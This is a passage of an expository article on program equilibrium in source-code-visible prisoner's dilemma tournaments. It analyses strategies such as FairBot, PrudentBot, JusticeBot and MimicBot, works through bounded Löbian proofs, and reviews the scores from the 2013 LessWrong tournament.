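A more careful author could test opponents against an unusual CooperateBot and keep its text secret, but an opponent can still recognise CooperateBot by its behaviour. TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues define for another purpose, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot is the only one of the six programs in the table that does, so TrollBot cooperates with it and defects against the other five and its own copy. TrollBot would also score 9 if it took the selective cooperator's place in the table.

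Both programs lose points by defecting against FairBot and PrudentBot, which would have cooperated with a program that provably cooperated with them. In the discussion before the 2013 contest, a reader described a program that exploits JusticeBot without this loss. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all cooperate with PrudentBot, so the program cooperates with them, and they cooperate with it. JusticeBot defects against PrudentBot, so the program defects against JusticeBot. JusticeBot still cooperates with the program, because the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

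If the judge joins the original five programs, it wins with 12 points. It gets 2 points each from CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and its own copy, 3 from JusticeBot, and 1 from DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot score 11 each, and the other three score 8 each.

The judge also bases its decision on a match it isn't playing, so other programs can exploit it in the same way. For example, a program might cooperate only if it can prove, in a strong enough system, that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. That program cooperates with PrudentBot, so the judge cooperates with it, but it defects against the judge because the judge cooperates with CooperateBot.

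### When exploiting CooperateBot pays

In a larger field, the best policy depends on how many CooperateBots and JusticeBots there are. Suppose there are *a* CooperateBots and *j* JusticeBots. A tolerant program such as FairBot cooperates with all of them and earns (a + j)R. A program that exploits CooperateBot, such as DefectBot or PrudentBot, earns aT + jP, because it and the JusticeBots defect against each other. The tolerant program would therefore gain by exploiting CooperateBot when

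a(T − R) > j(R − P).

The left side is what it gains from the CooperateBots, and the right side is what it loses by giving up mutual cooperation with the JusticeBots. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the condition reduces to a > j, as in the MamaBear example.

A selective cooperator earns aR + jT. It does better than DefectBot against these opponents when

j(T − P) > a(T − R),

which with the same payoffs means that 2j exceeds a. Here are the three policies' scores against two JusticeBots and various numbers of CooperateBots:

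| CooperateBots | JusticeBots | Cooperates with both | Exploits CooperateBot | Selective cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | 17 | 16 |

The selective cooperator beats the tolerant program in every row, by one point for each JusticeBot. JusticeBots therefore give an author a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot, but not with JusticeBot. If the field has *j* JusticeBots and a total of *f* FairBots and PrudentBots, the selective cooperator beats FairBot only when *j*(T − R) exceeds *f*(R − P), which with the usual payoffs means *j* exceeds *f*. In the six-program table, *j* is 1 and *f* is 2, so FairBot finishes a point ahead.

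The thresholds also depend on the temptation payoff, T. If T were 2.1 instead of 3, exploiting a CooperateBot would gain only a tenth of a point, and one JusticeBot would make exploiting nine CooperateBots unprofitable. If T were 4, a program would gain 2 points from each CooperateBot, and deterring it would take more than two JusticeBots per CooperateBot.

Authors usually have to choose before they know which programs they will face. Because the total score is a sum over matches, an author who wants the highest expected score can replace a and j in these conditions with their expected values. One contestant in 2013 reasoned this way. He thought common sense favoured exploiting CooperateBot, but that someone who expected more JusticeBots than CooperateBots should give up that gain for the chance to exploit the JusticeBots.

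Another contestant seems to have regretted this bet. In *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, he explains that his program cooperated with CooperateBot in the hope of tricking other entries, and that he was irritated to find three CooperateBots in the field. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a selective cooperator loses 3 points to DefectBot by cooperating with three CooperateBots and gains 2 for each JusticeBot it exploits, so it would have needed to exploit two to come out ahead. Programs like JusticeBot were not rare. Another entrant reports in the same thread that his program exploited entries that ran simple tests like the one in the sample, and that there were more of them than he had expected.

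### What punishing costs, and when a threat can work

JusticeBot and FairBot earn the same against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and JusticeBot. Against PrudentBot, FairBot earns R and JusticeBot earns P. Against a selective cooperator, FairBot earns P and JusticeBot earns S. In a field with *p* PrudentBots and *s* selective cooperators, JusticeBot therefore finishes behind FairBot by

p(R − P) + s(P − S).

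With the usual payoffs, JusticeBot loses one point for each PrudentBot and one for each selective cooperator. PrudentBot also loses one point when JusticeBot punishes it, so the two lose equally. CooperateBot gets none of its lost points back.

The punishment can change how programs treat CooperateBot only if other authors expect it while they can still change their programs. Even then, JusticeBot's author gains no points over submitting FairBot. Suppose the threat persuades a rival to submit FairBot instead of PrudentBot. JusticeBot then earns 2 from that rival, but FairBot would have earned 2 from either program. The CooperateBots do gain, because each earns 2 from the rival instead of 0. JusticeBot's author must therefore care about the CooperateBots or about finishing ahead of the rival, who earns one point less from each CooperateBot than an unpunished PrudentBot would have.

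Other authors will give in to this threat only if they believe it and expect enough JusticeBots that exploiting CooperateBot would lower their score. One JusticeBot in a field with five CooperateBots gives PrudentBot's author no reason to change the program. Each author also has little reason to submit a JusticeBot. If a field has more than enough of them to deter exploitation, any one of their authors could switch to FairBot and leave the deterrence to the others.

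One contestant in 2013 announced such a threat, saying he had submitted a program that cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. He admitted that someone could write a program to exploit it, but thought this would be tricky because he was not revealing his source code. A reader joked that he had really submitted the opposite, a program that defected against any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot, and nobody could rule this out from the announcement alone. Another contestant assumed that many of the programs already submitted would exploit the announced JusticeBot, and warned people who had not yet entered against submitting another.

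Publishing the source code would have made the threat more believable, but it would also have shown everyone which CooperateBot to recognise. An author who believed the threat could also have submitted the PrudentBot judge instead of FairBot. Both cooperate with CooperateBot, but the PrudentBot judge earns one more point than FairBot from each JusticeBot. If authors responded that way, the threat would protect CooperateBot, but JusticeBot would earn nothing from their programs.

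The threat need not have this weakness. A guarded JusticeBot could check both matches, cooperating only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and also proves that it cooperates with the guarded JusticeBot:

GJ(X) ↔ □X(CB) ∧ □X(GJ).

The second condition is FairBot's, so nobody can exploit the program. It still cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copy. All three provably pass the first check, so only the second remains, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation with FairBot and the copy as before. If the guarded version replaces JusticeBot in the six-program field, it scores 9 instead of 8, and the selective cooperator drops from 9 to 7, behind everyone else. The guarded version still finishes behind FairBot, which scores 10 again, because it continues to defect against PrudentBot. A better design can prevent exploitation, but any program that punishes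 PrudentBot this way loses the point it could have earned by cooperating.

### JustBot and TrollBot

JusticeBot chooses its move based on how its opponent treats CooperateBot, but the same kind of test can use another program. For example, JustBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduce, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

JustBot never checks how its opponent will treat JustBot, which looks like the same mistake. A program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot and defects against everything else exploits JustBot, but no modal agent can.

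JustBot cooperates under exactly the same condition as FairBot, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent, and PA can prove that they do. Their source code differs because FairBot has to refer to its own code, while JustBot can include a copy of FairBot's. A modal agent responds only to behaviour, so it must make the same move against both. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot, and therefore with JustBot.

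JusticeBot lacks this protection because it does not behave like CooperateBot. For example, it defects against DefectBot, while CooperateBot cooperates. TrollBot, a modal agent, exploits JusticeBot by detecting this difference. In 2013, the similar names led one reader to mistake the announced JusticeBot for JustBot and conclude that no modal agent could exploit it. The correction mentioned the PrudentBot judge, which is a modal agent.

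A modal agent must consult a third program to exploit the version of JusticeBot that searches for proofs. Suppose JusticeBot cooperates with an agent X of rank 0, which considers only its own match. Then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot, and so also that JusticeBot cooperates with X. As in Theorem 4.10, X cannot distinguish two opponents that both provably cooperate with it, so it cooperates with JusticeBot as it does with CooperateBot.

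TrollBot rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot, behaviour that almost every designer regards as a mistake. Even so, it can change which program scores best. Suppose a field has *d* DefectBots and *t* TrollBots. A program that starts cooperating with DefectBot loses P − S against each DefectBot, but gains R − P against each TrollBot if the two then cooperate. The change therefore raises its score when t(R − P) exceeds d(P − S), which with the usual payoffs means when TrollBots outnumber DefectBots.

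The condition has the same form as the one for JusticeBot. In both cases an author compares the number of programs that reward some behaviour with the number against which it loses points, regardless of whether the behaviour is admirable. A reader made a similar point in 2013 by jokingly suggesting that one should defect against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. In the first table, 3 of DefectBot's 7 points do come from CooperateBot, so someone who wanted to punish those who help defectors could make a case for this too.

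### Why no program is best against every opponent

No program can earn the highest possible payoff against every opponent, because for any program X there could be an opponent that defects against X alone. That opponent reacts only to the program's text, so even X with a comment added would do better against it. Barasz and colleagues state a version of this result for modal agents, which can't react to the text. If two modal agents ever behave differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. So for any two such agents, there are possible opponents that punish one for doing what earned it points elsewhere.

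A program can also do badly against an opponent that punishes nobody. The same paper describes a family of programs called WaitFairBot, each with a number K. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that WaitFairBot cooperates. Such a proof would also establish that PA+K is consistent, which PA can't prove if PA itself is consistent. FairBot therefore defects. WaitFairBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each earns 1.

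CooperateBot earns 2 against WaitFairBot, because PA+K proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues say that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omit the full proof because of its length and sketch it in a footnote. If they are right, a modal agent can reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K only if it also cooperates with DefectBot, which then exploits it.

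### Whether such judges would arise naturally

Barasz and colleagues accept that no program is best against all possible opponents, but suggest that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. These include agents that ignore what other programs will do, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that respond to it meaningfully, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, though they leave open how to make that reasoning precise.

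The payoffs partly support this reply. PrudentBot also checks how its opponent treats a third program, DefectBot, but that check earns it points by identifying CooperateBots it can exploit. JusticeBot's check earns it nothing that FairBot wouldn't have earned, and loses it a point against every PrudentBot. Designers who cared only about their own scores and could write either program would have no reason to choose JusticeBot over FairBot.

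In practice, though, FairBot is much harder to write. An entry that searches for proofs needs a theorem prover, a large piece of software that would have to reason about both itself and the opponent. In the 2013 contest, each program had ten seconds to do this. Running the opponent is far easier, but two programs that run each other may never finish. A programmer who wants to know whether an opponent is cooperative might therefore run it against CooperateBot, the simplest cooperator, and copy its move. The resulting program is JusticeBot, so someone who writes a JusticeBot may not have intended to punish anyone.

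The trial against CooperateBot predicts the opponent's move against JusticeBot fairly well. It is correct for CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and another JusticeBot, and wrong for the selective cooperator. It is correct for PrudentBot only because JusticeBot defects against PrudentBot, which therefore finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. A trial against DefectBot would be a much worse predictor. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, although both can cooperate with other programs, so TrollBot, which uses that trial, would be a poor way to approximate FairBot with less computation.

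The authors' reply is therefore convincing about TrollBot, and about any setting where the CooperateBots are viruses or rocks and nobody judges how players treat them. It is less convincing about JusticeBot in a contest between programmers, because some will write JusticeBot to oppose exploitation and others because it is easy to write. Someone entering such a contest can reasonably ignore TrollBot, but needs to estimate how many JusticeBots will enter.

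## MimicBot: programs that copy an opponent by simulating it

JusticeBot tests an opponent only against CooperateBot, so an opponent can cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect against JusticeBot. A program could prevent this by simulating the opponent against the program's own code and copying the opponent's move. The opponent could then get only mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Contestants worked out two versions of this program, called MimicBot, in the discussion before the 2013 contest.

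This method fails when both players use it. To choose its move, program A simulates B playing against A. The simulated B then simulates A playing against B, and so on. Each run has to wait for the one inside it, so none finishes. Two FairBots also depend on each other's moves, but they can find a proof about the whole computation without running it.

A program can't safely cooperate whenever its time is nearly up, because an opponent could stall on purpose and then defect. The chain of simulations has to end inside the nested runs, while the outermost program still copies the move its simulation returns.

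### A fixed number of simulations

One contestant proposed giving each MimicBot a rank. The result is the series of levels already described, in which each program copies its opponent's move against the program one level lower:

M₀(X) = cooperate, and Mₙ(X) = X(Mₙ₋₁).

Rank 0 is CooperateBot and rank 1 is JusticeBot. These ranks count simulations and are unrelated to the ranks of modal agents. The program holds a counter and can print its own source code with the counter lowered by one. When the counter reaches zero, the program prints a CooperateBot instead.

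Any two MimicBots cooperate with each other, whatever their ranks. For example, M₂ decides how to play M₃ by simulating M₃ against M₁. In that simulation, M₃ simulates M₁ against M₂, M₁ simulates M₂ against M₀, and M₂ simulates M₀. M₀ is CooperateBot, so it cooperates, and each program in the chain copies that move. MimicBots of every rank also cooperate with an ordinary CooperateBot and earn 2.

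To exploit rank n, an opponent must cooperate with rank n − 1 and defect against rank n. Suppose its author guesses that n is 10, and writes it to cooperate with ranks 0 to 9 and defect against everything higher. It earns 3 from rank 10, 2 from each lower rank and 1 from each higher rank. The higher ranks defect because their simulations show the opponent defecting against the rank just below their own. Reading the counter in the source code doesn't help, because a program that defects against whatever rank it reads will read n in the real game and n − 1 in the simulation, and defect in both.

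With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an opponent that switches from cooperating to defecting against rank n gains 1 point from each MimicBot of that rank and loses 2 against each MimicBot of rank n + 1. The switch raises its total score only if rank n has more than twice as many members as rank n + 1. The contestant therefore invited other late entrants to submit MimicBots of many different ranks, and suggested drawing the rank at random from 3 to 1,002. In the sketch he posted, however, the opponent would read an instruction to draw a random number in the real game but a plain number in every simulation. A program that detected this difference could cooperate with the simulated copies and defect against the original every time.

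He also claimed that an opponent of MimicBot could reach only mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A reader pointed out after the contest that this is not true of fixed ranks, because rank n copies how the opponent treats rank n − 1, and the opponent may treat rank n differently. The reader called the fixed-rank program "simply a higher-order justicebot" and gave PrudentBot as an example, which ends in mutual defection with every rank above 0.

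The same is true of any unexploitable program that exploits CooperateBot. If such a program defects against rank n, then rank n + 1 defects against it, so it must defect against rank n + 1 as well. Once it defects against rank 0, it must therefore defect against every higher rank.

This weakens one of the contestant's reasons for choosing rank 3 or higher, which was to leave other programs free to exploit CooperateBot and JusticeBot. Rank 2 defects against any program that defects against JusticeBot. To get rank 3 to cooperate, such a program would have to cooperate with rank 2 despite that defection and earn 0. Some entries might do that if they made exceptions for two known opponents and were otherwise lenient, but a careful conditional cooperator would not.

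### Stopping at random

The other version, which has no counter, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against MimicBot's exact source code and copies the opponent's move. The opponent receives the same source code in the simulation as in the real game, so its moves in the two can differ only by chance.

When this MimicBot meets its copy, each run either cooperates and stops, with probability ε, or starts another run. The chain ends with probability 1, and it can end only in cooperation, so both copies cooperate. Each player's move takes an average of 1/ε runs, including the first. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and a chain exceeds 100 runs about 0.6 per cent of the time.

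This MimicBot always cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability 0.05 and earns 0, and otherwise defects and earns 1, for an average of 0.95. DefectBot averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. MimicBot is therefore slightly exploitable, but this doesn't settle whether an opponent can profit from that.

Suppose an opponent cooperates with MimicBot with probability q. MimicBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. An opponent's average score is 2 points times the chance that MimicBot cooperates, plus 1 point times its own chance of defecting:

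2[ε + (1 − ε)q] + (1 − q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

This score rises with q exactly when ε is below one half, in which case always cooperating is the best reply and scores 2. At ε = 0.05, always defecting scores 1.10. A smaller ε makes defection less attractive but takes more computing time.

| ε | Average runs per move | MimicBot against DefectBot | DefectBot's score | Score of an opponent that cooperates |
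|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2 |

For other payoffs, always cooperating beats always defecting when ε is below (R − P)/(T − P). Caspar Oesterheld's 2022 paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit is two thirds. Two such programs form a program equilibrium even if one has ε = 0, since the other eventually stops the chain of simulations.

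Oesterheld published the design in 2019, in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, under the name ε-grounded FairBot. According to a later comment in the contest thread, that paper credits an online comment by Jessica Taylor and a conversation with Abram Demski, and the 2013 proposal seems to be older than either. *Characterising Simulation-based Program Equilibria* (2025), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, also studies equilibria between programs that simulate their opponents. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that none of the more robust designs then available was enough to prove Tennenholtz's general result about the payoffs that programs can support for games with any number of players.

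### Simulators against programs that look for proofs

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that random-stopping MimicBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, although a program that runs its opponent and one that proves theorems about it are not guaranteed to do so in general. Let m be the sentence "MimicBot cooperates with FairBot" and f the sentence "FairBot cooperates with MimicBot".

1. □m → f. This is FairBot's rule.
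2. f → m. If FairBot cooperates, MimicBot cooperates too, whether it stops at once or copies FairBot's move.
3. □m → m. This follows from the first two lines, and Löb's theorem then gives m.

FairBot finds the proof of m and cooperates. Random stopping differs from a fixed rank at line 2, because Mₙ copies the opponent's move against a different program. FairBot also cooperates with every fixed rank, but only because it cooperates with CooperateBot and the result for each rank follows from the result for the rank below.

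The proof is even shorter for CIMCIC, a program that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced in 2022. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against random-stopping MimicBot, that implication is line 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place. CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot, because it can prove that CooperateBot cooperates whatever CIMCIC does.

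PrudentBot is stricter and requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. MimicBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot 5 per cent of the time. PrudentBot therefore defects and averages 1.10, while MimicBot averages 0.95. Oesterheld proposes relaxing the check so that PrudentBot accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, so a threshold of 0.9 works when ε = 0.05. The relaxed PrudentBot still exploits CooperateBot, which never defects against DefectBot.

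With that change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and random-stopping MimicBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them. A fixed-rank MimicBot punishes PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot, whereas the random-stopping version responds only to how PrudentBot treats MimicBot.

### Proof searches with a limit

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues defined it, is not quite a program. If no proof exists that the opponent cooperates, a search through all possible proofs never ends, and no general method can tell in advance that it will run forever. Critch studied a version that any computer could in principle run. It searches all proofs of at most k characters, cooperates if one shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.

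Two copies find no proof and defect when k is very small, but they cooperate for every k above some threshold. Critch proved this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that if a statement about k has a proof of at most k characters, then the statement is true. By the theorem, the system then proves the statement for every sufficiently large k. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens with a very large k, none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. Most expected each copy to wait for the other until both searches ran out.

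The reason is that the argument hardly grows as the limit rises. Most of it is the same for every k, and writing down the number k takes only about log k digits. Eventually the limit leaves more than enough room. The one danger is that the system has to reason about its own proofs, which makes them longer. Critch thought it reasonable to expect them to lengthen by a constant factor. In their machine-checked version of the theory, Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is still good enough. (Even with all constants set to one, the sixteenth power of log₂ k falls below k only when k passes about 10³². That says how large a limit this bound would guarantee to be enough, and a smaller one may do.)

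Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and he lets the limit on the proof search increase with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs with large enough limits cooperate with each other. CooperateBot is fair by this definition because it always cooperates, so these programs cooperate with it too.

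PrudentBot does less well under a limit. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which requires proving that FairBot's search finds nothing. The unlimited PrudentBot uses a stronger set of axioms for this. Duclaux and colleagues examined a version that runs both checks in one system, with the same limit k as FairBot. Whether this version cooperates with FairBot, or with its own copy, depends on the open problem in logic of whether a system can prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. If it can't, these programs may all defect against each other. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot in either case.

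Among the twelve other programs they studied, Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings, including each program with its copy. The remaining nine depend on the same kind of question. They also corrected a claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "DIMCID cooperates" false, and a false statement implies anything, including the opponent's defection. Such a proof would therefore lead DIMCID to defect, so by Löb's theorem it defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough.

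### DupocBot against CupodBot

Duclaux and colleagues call the limited FairBot "DupocBot", short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The outcome when the two play each other was an open problem. Both would cooperate if DupocBot could prove that CupodBot cooperates, and both would defect if CupodBot could prove that DupocBot defects.

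The solution is to swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in both programs, including in the statements they try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues set up their proof system so that this swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length. Each proof search therefore succeeds or fails as it did before, and each swapped program makes the opposite move from its original. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the new match has the same two players, and DupocBot and CupodBot must make opposite moves.

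DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because the system proves only true statements. The only remaining possibility is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0 at every limit k. DupocBot would have cooperated too if it had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but no such proof fits within the limit.

The same swap shows that two CupodBots defect against each other for large k, since two DupocBots cooperate. Here are the average payoffs for each design, with long enough proof limits:

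| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rank MimicBot, rank 1 or higher | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Random-stopping MimicBot, ε = 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CIMCIC | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Adding an exception for CooperateBot

Every program in that table cooperates with CooperateBot and forgoes the third point that defecting would earn. An author who wants that point might add a line to MimicBot that makes it defect if the opponent looks like CooperateBot. One contestant in 2013 sketched a program with several exceptions of this kind, and another warned that the exceptions could stop the program from cooperating with its own copies.

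With fixed ranks, two copies defect against each other. The chain of simulations between them still ends in a CooperateBot, but the program facing that CooperateBot now recognises it and defects, and the defection passes back up through every level to the real game.

With random stopping, the harm is less obvious. Suppose the program runs its opponent once against DefectBot, and defects if the opponent cooperates there. Its own copy will occasionally stop at random during this test, cooperate with DefectBot and look like a CooperateBot. At ε = 0.05 that happens only one time in twenty, but the test runs again at every level of the simulation. If c is the probability that the program cooperates with its copy, then

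c = (1 − ε)[ε + (1 − ε)c], which gives c = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

At ε = 0.05, c is about 0.49. At each level the chain is about as likely to end in a false alarm as in deliberate cooperation, so the outcome is close to 50/50, and reducing ε doesn't help. The average payoff against a copy falls from 2 to 1.49, a loss equal to half of what the program gains from one CooperateBot.

The contestant who gave the warning suggested simulating the opponent against a plain MimicBot without the exception. Two copies of the resulting program cooperate about 90 per cent of the time, but it again judges opponents by how they play against a different program, so an opponent that cooperates only with the plain MimicBot can exploit it. It is safer to repeat the test and defect only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot all three times. False alarms then drop to about one in 8,000, and copies cooperate 99.75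 per cent of the time.

This repaired program earns 3 from CooperateBot, so JusticeBot always defects against it. MimicBots of higher rank cooperate with it more often, because at each level the program has another chance to cooperate at random and interrupt the chain of defections. A MimicBot of rank 3 cooperates with it about one time in ten, and one of rank 100 more than 99 per cent of the time.

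## The 2013 LessWrong tournament with visible source code

In the summer of 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, entered programs like these in a tournament. The forum had held a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas two years earlier, and some members had then asked for a version in which programs could read each other's source code. There were 21 entries, including three CooperateBots but no plain DefectBot. The winner ignored its opponents and defected at random 80 per cent of the time. But when one contestant reran the tournament 100 times, the program with the best average score was one that cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against every other program.

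### Rules and scoring

Each entry was a single Scheme function that took the opponent's source code as input and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each program played the 20 others once and did not play itself. Programs could run their opponents' code, draw random numbers and set timers. They could not open files, so an author who wanted a program to use its own text had to write a quine. Authors could describe their programs in public but could not share code. The prize for the highest total score was half a bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars.

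If a program ran out of time, crashed or returned anything other than C or D, it earned what a cooperator would have earned, while its opponent earned what it would have earned against a defector. If the opponent defected, for example, the failed program got 0 points and the opponent got 1. The organiser chose this rule so that nobody could gain points by stalling or by making another program stall.

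The payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0. With these numbers, a program's total has a simple form:

score = 2 × (opponents that cooperated with it) + (matches in which it defected).

An opponent's cooperation is always worth 2 points, and a program's own defection is always worth 1. The same scoring covers failures, which count as neither cooperation nor defection. CooperateBot never defects, so its score is twice the number of opponents that cooperated with it. The three CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, so 12, 13 and 14 opponents cooperated with them, respectively.

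### One official run and a hundred reruns

The organiser ran the tournament once. Programs that moved at random took the first three places, with 39, 38 and 36 points. Another entrant, selbram, then ran all the matches 100 more times and published the averages along with the test code. The table shows how the main entries did, with their ranks in brackets.

| Entrant | Program | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
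|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | selective cooperator | 33 (joint 7th) | 37.08 (1st) |
| selbram | simulator that defected in every official match | 34 (joint 4th) | 36.15 (2nd) |
| Margaret Sy | random, defects 80 per cent of the time | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| BloodyShrimp | simulator that exploited simple tests | 34 (joint 4th) | 34.37 (4th) |
| So8res | elaborate simulator | 33 (joint 7th) | 32.93 (5th) |
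| THE BLACK KNIGHT | random, 50 per cent | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
| rpglover64 | random, 50 per cent | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
| itaibn | random, with disguised code | 34 (joint 4th) | 28.42 (12th) |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24, 26, 28 (joint 18th, 14th, 11th) | 26.06 to 26.12 (16th to 18th) |

A single run involved a lot of luck. The CooperateBots behaved identically, yet one finished 11th and another joint 18th. In the reruns, their averages were within 0.06 of each other.

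Margaret Sy's program was good but also lucky. It should defect in 16 of 20 matches on average, but it defected in 19 in the official run. It would defect in 19 or more in only about 7 per cent of runs. The three additional defections gave it 3 extra points. It gained another point because ten opponents cooperated with it, compared with an average of 9.5 in the reruns.

A random player's moves change from run to run, so its score varies more than that of a program with fixed moves. This makes both very high and very low scores more likely in a single run, and only a very high score wins a prize. BloodyShrimp suggested in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that this was a large part of why people submitted random players, since the rules had announced beforehand that each pair would meet once.

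Averaging over 100 runs removes most, but not all, of the luck. The two programs that defected half the time worked in the same way, but their averages differ by 0.45. The official scores of the three CooperateBots suggest that the total of a program with fixed moves varies by about 2 points from run to run. An average of 100 runs would then be uncertain by about 0.2, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.3. Quinn led selbram by 0.93, and neither program added much randomness of its own, so Quinn's lead is unlikely to be chance.

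### Why defectors did well

The scoring formula also shows how opponents responded to each program. In the next table, the defection counts for the random players are the averages expected from their code. The counts for Quinn and selbram assume that their programs made the same moves in the reruns as in the official run.

| Program | Matches in which it defected | Opponents that cooperated with it | Average score |
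|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBots | 0 | 13.0 | 26.1 |
| The two 50 per cent players | 10 | 11.1 | 32.3 |
| Margaret Sy | 16 | 9.5 | 34.95 |
| selbram | 20 | 8.1 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | 17 | 10.0 | 37.08 |

In the first four rows, the score rises with the number of defections. Compared with CooperateBot, a program that defected in all 20 matches gained 20 points by defecting and lost about 10 because about five fewer opponents cooperated with it. Always defecting would have scored lower than always cooperating only if it had lost a program the cooperation of more than half its opponents, instead of about a quarter.

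Many entries made some attempt to reward cooperation, but others cooperated or defected for reasons that had little to do with how an opponent would treat them. The three CooperateBots and four random players ignored their opponents, so a program scored one point less by cooperating with any of those seven than by defecting.

Even so, most programs cooperated with CooperateBot. Each CooperateBot played two other CooperateBots, four random players and 14 other entries. Since 13 opponents cooperated with it on average, nine or ten of those 14 must have cooperated. One commenter called this "utterly insane in context". Cooperating with CooperateBot made sense only for an author who expected other programs to check for it, as Quinn did.

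### Quinn's bet on gullible testers

Quinn, one of the contestants, hoped to trick other entries by submitting a program that cooperated with CooperateBot. Against every other opponent, the program waited nine seconds and then defected. In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Quinn named entry B, by Watson Ladd, as one of the intended victims.

Quinn's program lost 3 points on the CooperateBots compared with selbram's, which did nearly what a DefectBot would have done. To make up for that, Quinn's program had to fool two testers, worth 2 points each. In the official run, eight opponents cooperated with it, only one more than cooperated with selbram's, so Quinn lost to selbram 33 to 34.

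In the reruns, the difference was about two cooperators (10.0 against 8.1). Two fooled testers would give Quinn a lead of 4 − 3 = 1 point, and the actual lead was 0.93. The bet Quinn seemed to regret after the official run was therefore good on average.

The agreement between those figures doesn't prove that exactly two testers fell for the trick, because some entries may have treated the two programs differently for other reasons. HonoreDB's program, for instance, cooperated with selbram's in the official run but ran out of time against Quinn's. If the same happened in the reruns, about three other entries must have cooperated with Quinn's program but not with selbram's. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot cooperated with selbram's program because the word "quine" appeared in its code.

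Based on other participants' accounts, the most likely explanation for most of the lead is that programs that tested their opponents were fooled. BloodyShrimp exploited a surprising number of programs that ran simple tests, and a selective cooperator would have exploited the same kind of program.

The nine-second delay was a separate idea, and probably a mistake. Quinn reasoned that an opponent that ran the program more than once, against anything other than CooperateBot, would detect that it was a defector and defect too. The delay would make that opponent run out of time and score 0 instead of 1, while Quinn would still get 1. But HonoreDB's program might have cooperated if it had been able to finish. In that case, the delay lowered Quinn's score by 2 points and left HonoreDB's at 0.

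### Other programs that tried to read their opponents

selbram had not set out to write a DefectBot. The entry was a MimicBot with an added check that the opponent could reproduce its own source code properly. The check was supposed to catch CooperateBots, random players and other programs that did not simulate their opponents in any meaningful way. selbram expected many more MimicBots in the field, and much more mutual cooperation.

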